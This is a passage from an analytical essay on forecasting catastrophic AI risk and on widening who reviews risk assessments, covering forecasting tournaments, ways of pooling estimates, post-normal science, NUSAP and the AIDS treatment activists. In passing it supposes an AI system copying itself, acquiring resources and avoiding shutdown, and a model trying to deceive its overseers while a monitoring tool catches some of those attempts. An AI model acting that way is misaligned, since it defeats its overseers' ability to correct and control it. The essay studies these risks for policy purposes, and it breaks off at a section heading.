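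| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The specialists did better on all four, which supports the view that knowing a field helps people predict it. But specialists made the larger errors on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, about twice the superforecasters' figure and sixty times the actual amount. Perhaps specialists in both fields simply expected faster progress than the generalists did, and only AI progressed that fast.

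The institute also compared the participants with educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at roughly the third percentile. This is strong evidence against treating a quick opinion poll as a forecast, but weaker evidence about how well citizens could forecast with time and briefing, since the tournament's participants had months to work on their answers.

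Two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend, beat the individual forecasters. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A good record from a quiet period may therefore reflect a habit of expecting little change. That habit produces accurate forecasts in most years, but it would lead forecasters to miss a sudden catastrophe.

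Combining forecasts helped much more than choosing between specialists and superforecasters. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat extending the trend. For short-range questions, a panel's organisers therefore gain more from pooling the answers of many informed people than from deciding which group is more expert.

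These results did not settle who was right about the long run. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero. With only 38 questions and participants mostly of similar ability, the test could easily have missed a modest relationship. But Tetlock and Karger's approach depends on evidence that people who are accurate in the short run have better views about extinction, and so far there is none. The next large set of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

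### The effect of asking differently

The wording of a question can change an estimate of extinction risk far more than the choice of forecaster. When the institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance that humanity would be extinct by 2100, the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, it showed people examples of probabilities, including the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

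The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Both versions influence the answers, since asking for a percentage draws people towards whole numbers and listing extremely rare events encourages very small answers. One of the institute's employees, writing in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect on the tournament's participants, because most specialists already had opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still change an estimate by a factor of 750.

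Superforecasters, despite their experience with probabilities, also disagreed widely. Among those who gave an answer above zero, the highest estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. The group's median of 0.38% looks precise only because it does not show this spread. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers do not yet know how to obtain good forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

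### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether a smaller and more intensive debate would bring people's views closer together. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The worried participants were all specialists, recommended by people in effective altruism and by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

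The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking, partly on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. At the start, the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants said their views had changed for reasons other than the project's arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the gap.

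The institute then looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. If it happened, their estimate of the risk of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If it did not, consistency would require their estimate to fall only to about 0.09%. The institute expected one of its strongest cruxes to narrow a gap of more than twenty percentage points by only about one.

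Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They also both saw a substantial chance that AI would cause extinction or another very bad outcome, such as a huge fall in population, over the next thousand years: 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

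The groups also reasoned differently. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. Worried participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and expected humanity to do badly against something more intelligent. Forecasting tournaments probably favour the sceptics' starting point, since predictions of slow change are usually right over two years, though they could still be wrong for a technology without precedent.

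### How to combine two groups that disagree

A policy-maker who wants one number from these 22 people has to choose how to combine their answers. If everyone in each group held that group's final median, 20% or 0.12%, the plain average would be (20 + 0.12) / 2, or about 10%.

Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 20% becomes 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and 0.12% becomes 0.0012 / 0.9988, or about 0.0012. Their geometric mean is the square root of their product, about 0.0173, which converts back to a probability of 0.0173 / 1.0173, or about 1.7%. The same people's beliefs now produce an estimate about six times lower.

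The plain average is correct for someone who thinks the two groups are equally likely to have the true probability. The geometric mean of odds has the advantage of responding to new evidence in the same way as the individual estimates, so a discovery that doubles everyone's odds also doubles the pooled odds. But it gives great influence to anyone with an extremely low estimate, and a single answer of zero would make the result zero.

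The make-up of the panel matters just as much.

| Share of worried members | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 5.1% | 0.45% |
| One half | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| Three quarters | 15.0% | 6.2% |

Someone who could choose both the panel's members and the method of pooling their estimates could get any figure from under 0.5% to 15% without changing anyone's mind. Eight weeks of deliberation had a much smaller effect, lowering an evenly divided panel's plain average from 12.6% to 10.1% and its geometric mean from 1.8% to 1.7%. An assessment that publishes only its pooled figure omits the choices that most affected that figure.

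### What panels thought in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, it asked about the chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives median answers of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Including more members of the public would have lowered a panel's estimate on this question. The public was nevertheless more pessimistic about AI in general. In the previous survey, 42% of the public expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts.

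The panel also considered a much larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Experts gave separate estimates for a world where AI is only a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
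| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Technical specialists study the speed of AI progress directly, and here it changes the estimate for 2050 or 2100 by a factor of five. Superforecasters have revised their views on it quickly. In 2022 they were more doubtful than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Since the previous summer, they had also raised their estimates of AI's likely impact on society about twice as much as the experts had. Willingness to change one's mind is one of the qualities Tetlock and Karger value in forecasters.

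All the groups may still be underestimating the pace of AI progress. In the same survey, they forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with that reliability by the end of 2026. Their median forecasts were between 3 and 4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study of 272 AI experts. The organisers chose them for their knowledge and experience, without testing their accuracy. Candidates needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. The organisers found them through a database, colleagues' recommendations, professional networks and a self-nomination form. Of the 826 people they invited through the database or recommendations, 163 (20%) completed the survey.

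In each round, the experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They then saw the whole group's answers, with anonymous reasons, and could revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and exchanging reasons can clear up misunderstandings. But the procedure cannot correct an error that most of the experts share.

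On average, these experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe, such as a million deaths, by 2030 under business as usual. Experts on the institute's panel gave at most a 25% chance that any AI event would kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2031. It would be surprising if both groups were right, since the first estimate covers only one category of risk and has a far higher threshold for deaths.

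Part of the difference comes from method. The Delphi study averaged its answers, which a few very high ones could raise, while the institute reported medians. The Delphi definition also included harms to rights and institutions, such as a global collapse of democracy. The organisers acknowledge that their experts had no proven forecasting record, that worried people may have been more likely to volunteer, and that specialists may be especially concerned about their own subjects. They preferred specialists because they thought generalists would not know enough to distinguish 24 technical risks. That is a good reason to use the study to compare risks, but its percentages deserve less confidence.

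### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire because they have records of many fires, and engineers can use well-tested physics to calculate the chance that a bridge will fail. Neither basis exists for human extinction by AI. On this view, a forecaster who gives a figure is only putting a number on a personal belief, and governments should not restrict people's activities because of it.

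Karger replies, in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, that policy already relies on such beliefs. Whether legislators hold a hearing on AI extinction or ignore the subject, they are making an assumption about whether the risk is large enough to matter. Written forecasts let others see and dispute these assumptions. Karger compares them to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have conducted since the 1960s. The comparison is only partly convincing, because economists can regularly check their forecasts against published inflation figures and learn from their mistakes.

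Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock respond to a related objection, that forecasts soon become no better than chance as they look further ahead. They think forecasting would be worthwhile even if people could predict only one to five years ahead, because small, timely adjustments can prevent a disaster that nobody could have predicted decades earlier. This is a good defence of forecasts about next year's AI systems, but it gives little support to an estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100.

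An author on the blog Planned Obsolescence who is very worried about AI gives a more sympathetic reply. The author agrees that societies are right to distinguish speculation from established science, and fears that weakening this norm would lead to vaccine bans sooner than to sensible AI regulation. But scientific agreement can take too long. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming that carbon dioxide from human activity would cause, roughly eighty years before scientists reached a consensus. AI is changing so quickly that METR had to abandon the design of one experiment because programmers did not want to risk working without AI. The author proposes doing the research faster and building enough agreement to justify serious technical standards in time.

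Narayanan and Kapoor are largely right about extinction probabilities. A figure that can fall by a factor of 750,000 when the format changes, or by a factor of six when the averaging method changes, should not determine how strict a law is. Their objection is much weaker against forecasts that can soon be checked, such as when a model will pass a particular test of dangerous abilities. A government could decide in advance what it will do if a model passes, without agreeing on any probability of extinction.

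Even short-range questions need careful wording. The institute's 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count the suspension, because Anthropic had already released the models. A forecaster who had predicted almost exactly this action would have received no credit.

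### AI systems as forecasters

If a proven record makes someone an expert, AI systems may soon qualify. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* rates the best AI systems and the best human forecasters as about equal as of July 2026, with AI perhaps slightly ahead in finance and humans slightly ahead elsewhere. On the forecasting site Metaculus, standard AI models were approaching the accuracy of the users' combined prediction but remained well below the site's professional forecasters. Systems with extra software to guide their research did better. In the spring Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions, humans took the first two places and a system from the company Preseen came third.

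Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance limits how well anyone can do. Metaculus users disagreed, giving a 95% chance that an AI system would win the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, before 2030.

Cost may matter more than a small difference in accuracy. One AI forecasting system took five minutes and $8 to estimate the chance that American respiratory infections would halve by 2040. It gave 7%, within a human superforecaster's range of 5–10%. At that price, a risk panel could check hundreds of its assumptions and repeat the exercise every month. The panel would have to consider independence, though, because these systems usually run on models from the companies whose products it is assessing.

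AI forecasters also share human forecasters' weakness on questions unlike those in their records. Astral Codex Ten's author asked two systems about a US-China treaty to slow AI development, with technical checks on data centres, and they gave it chances of 1% and 2.2%. The author, whose movement is campaigning for such a treaty, decided that this was probably not the kind of question the systems predict well, and remained hopeful.

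## The case for extended peer communities

Nobody can check specialists' or forecasters' answers about AI catastrophe before governments and companies have to act. Environmental policy has long had the same problem. In *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (1993), Funtowicz and Ravetz argued that when scientists cannot settle a question in time, a wider group should judge whether their work is good enough to act on. They called this group an extended peer community, because its members assess the science behind a policy decision the way a scientist's peers review a paper.

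The term "post-normal" alludes to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who called routine puzzle-solving within an unquestioned framework "normal science". Funtowicz and Ravetz thought normal science was not enough where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". One of their main examples was sea-level rise, because a port may have to start moving people and buildings long before anyone knows how far or how fast the water will rise. Funtowicz has since added the COVID-19 pandemic. He does not want post-normal science to replace normal science, which he considers necessary but insufficient for such decisions.

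### Two axes and three zones

Funtowicz and Ravetz sort problems with a diagram. The horizontal axis shows systems uncertainty, which is low when the task is to discover a particular fact and high when it is to understand or manage something complex. The vertical axis shows decision stakes, meaning all the costs, benefits and values at issue for the people involved. Two curves around the corner where both are low divide the diagram into three zones.

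Applied science lies nearest the corner, where uncertainty and stakes are both low. Standard procedures can deal with the uncertainty, as when an engineer runs an established programming test on a new AI model. Professional consultancy comes next, where uncertainty or stakes are moderate and the work needs personal judgement. An example is designing a test of whether a model deceives its overseers. Funtowicz and Ravetz point out that nobody should expect two safety engineers to produce the same hazard analysis of a complex plant, and that asking for a second opinion does not insult the first doctor. The outer zone is post-normal science, where uncertainty, stakes or both are high. A decision about whether to build AI systems that can improve themselves would belong there.

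In Funtowicz and Ravetz's diagram, the outer zone of post-normal science contains the inner ones, so a post-normal problem still includes plenty of routine science. They do not dispute the competence of the people who do it. A single AI risk report can involve work in all three zones, which includes scoring a test, judging whether the score means anything, and arguing that the remaining danger is acceptable.

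The diagram and the famous phrase do not quite match. The phrase lists four conditions, and apparently all of them must hold. In the diagram, a high value on either axis is enough to put a problem in the outer zone, and neither axis measures urgency. By the diagram alone, a bridge that engineers understand perfectly could need an extended peer community if enough people disagreed about building it. The four conditions are stricter, and therefore a better test of whether AI needs such a community.

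### Quality as the standard

Researchers normally aim at truth, or at least at well-established fact. Funtowicz and Ravetz (2010) say in *Post-Normal Science* that this aim may be a luxury in post-normal conditions. They replace it with quality, which depends as much on how well people carried out the work as on what they concluded.

Giving up on truth would be a mistake, because people value careful methods mainly for leading to right answers more often than careless ones. A team could follow every procedure for assessing risk and still miss the danger. But a more modest version of the idea is sensible. Readers can check whether a risk report discloses its assumptions and whether its conclusion is firmer than its evidence, even though nobody can find out before a model's release whether a 1% estimate of catastrophe was correct.

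Funtowicz and Ravetz present wider review as the next step in an existing trend. In basic research, colleagues in the same field judge the process. In applied science, users also judge the product, and in professional consultancy, clients help to judge the work although they lack the technical skill. When research guides policy, someone must also judge its purpose, and everyone with a stake can claim a part in that. The analogy with clients is weaker for extinction risk, because nobody assessing that risk will have an outcome to judge by. A patient can at least tell whether an operation helped, though not whether the surgeon used the best technique.

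Funtowicz and Ravetz (1994) give their best illustration in *The worth of a songbird*, which examines William Nordhaus's 1991 estimate that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cost the United States 0.26% of national income. The figure came from a table with eleven entries. Five had no number, and the entry for farms ranged from a loss of $10.6 billion to a gain of $9.7 billion. Nordhaus then used what he called a hunch to suggest that the true cost was below 2%. A reader without training in climate economics can see that the second decimal place in 0.26% is meaningless.

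Funtowicz and Ravetz also wrongly claimed that Nordhaus had added up his table incorrectly. They said the total should be a loss of $8.55 billion instead of $6.23 billion, but their figure comes from counting a $1.16 billion gain on heating as a loss. The range they proposed, from a loss of 0.44% to a gain of 0.4%, covers only the farm entry. With the other entries included, it runs from a loss of about 0.7% to a gain of about 0.2%. Their main criticism still holds, because that range is far too wide to justify two decimal places. Reviewers from outside the field therefore found a real defect but also made an error that an economist who knew the table would probably have caught.

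### What extended peers do

The main job of extended peers is to review and challenge claims. People who live near a source of pollution notice its effects early and have a strong reason to question official reassurances, so Funtowicz and Ravetz compare them to the referees of a scientific paper. Referees look for mistakes rather than vote on what is true, so one who finds a mistake is useful even if five others missed it.

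Funtowicz and Ravetz have not always compared extended peer communities to referees. In 1993 they said that their case rested on the need to check the work properly, not on a general wish for more democracy. Their later tutorial likens widening the peer community to giving women the vote. Voters do not have to show that they understand the issues, so this comparison suggests a right to take part, whereas the comparison with referees suggests a job that some people do better than others.

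Extended peers also bring what Funtowicz and Ravetz call "extended facts": anecdotes, informal surveys, and official information published unofficially, such as a leaked report. For AI, these might include a nurse's list of the times a hospital's AI system recommended the wrong dose, or a memo showing that a company had skipped a test. Such evidence is often incomplete (the nurse may not have recorded the days when nothing went wrong), but it can show researchers where to look. Funtowicz and Ravetz give the example of Lyme disease, which is spread by ticks. Local people noticed a pattern in the vague symptoms before scientists identified the disease.

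Nobody can collect extended facts about human extinction by AI. But people outside the field can know a great deal about events that could lead to a disaster, such as how staff respond to an alarm or how often a manager overrules a safety officer.

### How NUSAP would record an estimate of AI risk

Funtowicz and Ravetz designed a notation, NUSAP, to stop people from quoting a number without stating its weaknesses. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. They explain the last three through an analogy with target shooting. Spread describes how tightly the shots cluster, and assessment describes how close the cluster is to the bull's-eye. Pedigree concerns the more basic question of whether there is a target at all.

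Assessors score pedigree by asking how people produced the number. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) lists four typical criteria, each scored on a five-point scale: how closely the measure represents the thing of interest, how good the data are, how rigorous the method was, and how far anyone has checked the result independently. The Dutch environmental assessment agency has adopted the approach in its guidance on uncertainty. NUSAP can also record opinions. In their 1990 book, Funtowicz and Ravetz applied it to experts' guesses about the future price of a cartel-controlled commodity.

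The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament could look like this in NUSAP. The entries are only an illustration, and neither the notation's inventors nor the tournament's organisers chose them.

| Category | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Numeral | 0.38 |
| Unit | Percentage chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 (median answer, 2022) |
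| Spread | Highest answer about 100 billion times the lowest answer above zero |
| Assessment | Low reliability; could be far too high or far too low |
| Pedigree (0 = worst, 4 = best) | Representation 1; data 1; method 2; independent checks 0 |

Representation scores 1 because the tournament measured people's beliefs, which may have little to do with the actual chance of extinction. The data also score 1 because the answers were educated guesses. The method scores 2 because the organisers used careful procedures, though nobody has shown that they work for very unlikely events. Independent checks score 0 because nothing has yet confirmed the long-range estimates. Another assessor might reasonably change any of these scores by a point.

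A minister who saw the whole record would be less likely to treat 0.38% as a measurement. But people will also argue about the scores. David Wojick, who analyses policy disputes, said in a discussion with Funtowicz that the two sides often disagree most about the degree of uncertainty. An assessor who wanted to discredit an estimate could give it a poor pedigree score, so the reasons for each score matter more than the scores.

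### Sensitivity auditing

Saltelli and colleagues extended these ideas to mathematical models through sensitivity auditing. In an ordinary sensitivity analysis, modellers vary all the uncertain inputs together to see which ones change the result most. Sensitivity auditing also covers the choices people made before they built the model. Its seven rules are to watch for models used mainly to impress, look for unstated assumptions, check whether modellers have understated the uncertainty of their inputs, find the most important assumptions before critics do, aim for transparency, do the right sums, and focus on the question the model is supposed to answer.

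In 2000, the Health Council of the Netherlands found a fairly consistent association between living near overhead power lines and childhood leukaemia. The government asked its public-health institute how many cases the lines would cause if the association were causal, and the institute calculated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, out of about 110. De Jong and colleagues later found 35 assumptions behind this figure. The most influential was that the lines cause leukaemia. The assumptions that mattered most tended to have the weakest support, and the most troublesome were hidden in numbers borrowed from other disciplines.

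Saltelli and colleagues conclude that models need a much wider peer community. The example supports part of that conclusion. Experts, some from the institute that had made the calculation, reviewed and ranked the assumptions at a workshop. This is good evidence for bringing in several disciplines and setting aside time to look for assumptions, but it gives little evidence about whether ordinary citizens would have found them.

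An auditor could ask similar questions about a simple average of AI forecasts, starting with who chose the panel and why they gave each answer equal weight.

### The argument in steps

Put together, the case for applying all this to AI runs as follows.

1. Some policy questions combine uncertain facts, disputed values, high stakes and urgent decisions.
2. Nobody can establish the right answer to such a question before the decision, so people have to judge the quality of the assessment instead.
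3. Quality depends partly on assumptions and purposes that specialists in one field tend to overlook.
4. People from other fields, and people whom the decision affects, notice some of these and know relevant facts that the specialists lack.
5. Catastrophic risk from AI is a question of this kind.
6. Therefore, people from other fields and affected people should help to judge assessments of catastrophic risk from AI.

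The case for extended peer communities depends mostly on the claim that outsiders notice what specialists miss. That may be true of sheep farming or pollution but false of neural networks. Even where it is true, it only supports including the outsiders who are likely to notice something, whereas Funtowicz and Ravetz would admit everyone who wants to take part.

### Does AI meet the four conditions?

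The facts about AI catastrophe are uncertain in different ways. Funtowicz and Ravetz are concerned with uncertainty that more data and computing power will not remove. The probability of extinction by 2100 fits that description well, but the present abilities of a particular model do not. Treating every question about AI as post-normal would invite people to debate things they could test.

Values are in dispute too, though almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. People disagree about how much risk is worth taking for faster medical progress, whether losses in one country count against profits in another, and which side bears the burden of proof. Funtowicz and Ravetz stress that regulators will treat the same pollutant differently depending on whether they presume it safe until proven dangerous or dangerous until proven safe. Philosophers call the related problem of how much evidence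 to demand "inductive risk."

The stakes are high, and Funtowicz and Ravetz note that an institution that feels seriously threatened by a policy may challenge every step of the scientific argument, even if the science is fairly certain. An AI company facing an expensive restriction would have a motive to do this, and could justify it by appealing to uncertainty and the need for plural perspectives. Wide review can therefore help a company delay a decision as well as help critics improve it.

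Urgency is the hardest condition to interpret. Decisions about AI must be made within weeks or months, whereas sea-level rise allows decades of planning, and even then Funtowicz and Ravetz admit that agreement can be slow. They cite lead in petrol as a success because people eventually agreed, without conclusive evidence, that the danger to health was unacceptable. Expert opinion on other substances, such as dioxin, has swung back and forth.

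Urgency supports part of the case for extended peer communities. If a decision cannot wait for proof, somebody has to decide whether weak evidence is good enough, and specialists have no special authority over that choice. But urgency is no reason to think that a larger group will work faster, and newcomers need time to learn. Companies reuse their lists of dangers, thresholds and testing methods for many models, so a wide group could review these between releases. The same group would be poorly suited to reviewing one new model's results within a fortnight.

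### The AIDS treatment activists

The best-documented case of outsiders changing technical work comes from the American AIDS epidemic. In *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, Epstein (1995) studied activists who influenced the design of clinical trials for AIDS drugs in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Most of the leading activists had no scientific training. They first demanded faster access to experimental drugs, then turned to how researchers tested them.

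Before the activists could do much, they had to learn the science. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary. Brenda Lein took home a stack of papers about a foot high and at first did not understand a word. Activists attended conferences, read trial plans and asked sympathetic scientists for help. The virologist Douglas Richman remembered Harrington's first lecture as so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but he later considered Harrington a sophisticated and important contributor.

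The activists' main technical argument was about the rules for entering a trial. Researchers wanted similar patients who took no other medicines, so that they could isolate a drug's effect more easily. Terry Sutton, who was in danger of going blind from an infection, could not join a trial because he had already taken another drug for it. According to the activists, such rules led some patients to lie to get into trials and take other medicines in secret, while other trials could not find enough patients. The rules were therefore making the data less reliable, although they were meant to do the opposite. Patients knew this from experience, but researchers could not have learned it from the data, which recorded what patients had told them.

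Alvan Feinstein, an authority on clinical trials at Yale, had already described the alternative in 1983. He distinguished "fastidious" trials, which use uniform groups of patients, from "pragmatic" ones, which include the variety that doctors meet in practice. The activists took the pragmatic side and found allies among doctors and statisticians. They won broader entry criteria, more varied groups of patients and permission for participants to take other medicines during trials. They also gained full votes on the National Institutes of Health committees that oversaw AIDS drug development. According to *AIDS and Objectivity*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Epstein's book on the subject, these conflicts transformed how the US drug regulator works.

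Epstein shows that the activists changed the trials, but not that the trials then gave more accurate answers. Several leading activists later moved back towards stricter trials because they wanted firmer evidence, as hopes of a quick cure faded and the benefits of existing drugs remained in dispute. Others accused them of losing touch with the people they represented. Still, the activists supplied information that the researchers needed and lacked, which strongly supports letting patients review trial designs.

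The case applies only partly to AI. Researchers had to listen to the activists because trials needed willing patients and the activists could bring more than a thousand people to a demonstration. AI companies do not need consent from the people a catastrophe would harm. The patients also had direct experience of the disease and the trials. Some people have comparable experience of AI, such as hospital staff who use it every day or security workers who deal with AI-assisted attacks, and they could criticise assumptions about how AI behaves outside a laboratory. However, nobody has experienced a superhuman AI system escaping control.

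The activists also fall within the limit on participation that Collins and Evans defend, because they acquired expertise before anyone gave them a vote. So they are weaker evidence for including people who have a stake in AI but have not studied it.

### Who belongs, and who chooses?

Critics can fairly object that Funtowicz and Ravetz never settle who belongs to an extended peer community. In 1993 they included everyone with a stake in the issue, and in their later tutorial, everyone with "a desire to participate". For a polluted river, the two groups might be nearly the same few hundred people. But everyone on Earth has a stake in AI catastrophe, while those who want to participate are mostly campaigners, company employees and people who are already worried.

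A successful movement also may not speak for the people it claims to represent. Epstein reports that the leading AIDS activists were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men, although the epidemic affected many other groups. One activist said afterwards, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." As some members became experts, a new division appeared inside the movement between the "lay experts" and everyone else.

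Defenders can reply that ordinary peer review has no theory of membership either, and that science manages well enough with an editor picking two or three referees. But an editor can start from an agreed field and a list of people who have published in it. Funtowicz and Ravetz imagine a facilitator who looks for common ground among people with different views, but they do not say who should appoint this person. The facilitator would presumably have some influence over who attends, so an AI company that made the appointment could choose agreeable critics and call them an extended peer community.

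### Knowledge and interest

Another objection is that having a stake in a question does not mean knowing much about it. Funtowicz and Ravetz anticipate this, granting that people might call local residents ignorant of theory and biased by self-interest. They answer that experts lack practical knowledge and are unaware of some of their own biases. This may be true, but combining two biased groups does not remove the bias, especially if both lean the same way.

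Lyme disease, one of the examples used by advocates of extended peer communities, also shows the danger. Epstein reports that the organisers of a 1992 international conference on the disease restored several presentations they had rejected, after patients' groups demanded it. Whether or not the presentations were good, the groups got them back through pressure, without first persuading the reviewers that rejecting them was a mistake.

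In *The worth of a songbird*, Funtowicz and Ravetz give a partial answer. They accept both research and advocacy as legitimate, but condemn advocacy that pretends to be research. On that basis, a campaigner and a company scientist could both help review an AI risk report if they declared their interests and gave arguments that others could check. Even if their interests had made them look harder for flaws, others could use the evidence to judge whether those flaws were real.

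Farrell defends the theory against the charge that it conceals a political preference, and treats the call to democratise expertise as a recommendation based on evidence. This is the right defence, but it means the recommendation should be only as strong as the evidence in each field. Medicine and pollution offer several good cases, but there is hardly any comparable record for catastrophic risk from AI.

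### When the outsiders are wrong

Funtowicz and Ravetz acknowledge that extended peer communities will make errors of their own, but offer no rule for recognising them. In 1993 they suggested that complementary medicine could be considered a model case of post-normal science, and noted that it was growing steadily despite opposition. A treatment can become popular without working, and only a well-designed trial can show whether it works. If patients believe a remedy cures cancer and a trial finds otherwise, the trial's results should take precedence.

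Funtowicz could answer that this objection misunderstands the proposal, since he does not contest reliable knowledge in its proper place. He also describes resolving a policy issue as a process, and thinks some issues may have no solution. This is reasonable for conflicts of values, but it does not help a panel when a hospital manager and a model tester disagree about whether a safeguard will work, because one of them is wrong and people may rely on the answer.

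Scientific journals handle such disagreements by requiring authors to answer a referee's objection, though not to accept it, and having an editor decide whether the answer is good enough. Extended peers could have the same right to a written answer, without any power to change an estimate. However, the proposal has no equivalent of the editor. At Anthropic, company leaders approve the risk assessments, so they would be judging the replies to their own critics.

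## The case for more disciplines and a public say over acceptable risk

Funtowicz and Ravetz do not specify which outsiders should judge an assessment. Other critics of narrow expertise are more specific. They want sociologists, lawyers, historians and disaster researchers to help write the assessment, because AI risk comes from institutions and incentives as well as from machines. They also want the public to decide how much risk is acceptable, because a small group with unusual values should not decide it for everyone. The first proposal depends on what those disciplines know, and the second depends partly on whether anyone can estimate a risk without also judging how much of it to accept.

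### What other disciplines could add

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson made the first proposal in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), published in the journal *Science* shortly after the British government had put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI models. They called the main technical agenda for AI safety inadequate and said that only a "sociotechnical approach", which treats the people and organisations around a model as part of the system, could limit the dangers. They also noted that big AI companies were cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products while saying they were investing heavily in safety research.

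How well a safeguard works depends partly on the organisation using it. Suppose a monitoring tool catches 95% of a model's attempts to deceive its overseers, but staff act on only half of its alarms because a launch is due. Staff then act on 47.5% of the attempts. Improving the tool to 99% would raise that to 49.5%, while getting staff to act on 90% of alarms would raise it to 85.5%. Engineers can measure how many attempts the tool catches, but people who study organisations know more about why staff ignore alarms.

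Model testers mostly study the hazard an AI system poses, which is only one part of a risk as disaster researchers divide it. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) recommends the scheme that climate scientists use, which also covers people's exposure to the hazard, their vulnerability to it, and the dangers of the response. A moderate volcanic eruption, for example, can be catastrophic if it hits critical infrastructure. For an AI system that can break into hospital networks, exposure would be the number of hospitals that run the same software, and vulnerability would include how long each could operate using paper records. A government shutting down every network in a panic would be a response risk.

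In 2025 Nelson proposed that AI adopt the approach genomics takes to ethical, legal and social implications, with community engagement at its centre (Nerlich, 2025, *Participation at the core*). The Human Genome Project's American funders set aside 3–5% of their budgets for research on those implications. This gave steady work to scholars whom the project would otherwise have had little reason to pay, but it gave them no power over what the geneticists did next. An AI company could similarly fund excellent sociology and ignore its findings.

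Governments seem to neglect the social side. The EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports that AI safety was one of the fastest-growing areas of governance in an index of 135 countries, but much of the activity concerned technical safeguards. Only 49 countries had frameworks on misinformation and violence that AI makes easier, and there was credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35. Most of these harms fall well short of catastrophe, so the figures are a better argument for wider AI policy than for changing who estimates catastrophic risk. There is little direct evidence that adding sociologists or lawyers makes those estimates more accurate. The argument for including them relies on what happened with other hazards, and on the plausible idea that someone who has studied cases of ignored alarms will ask about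 them.

### Cremer and Kemp's argument

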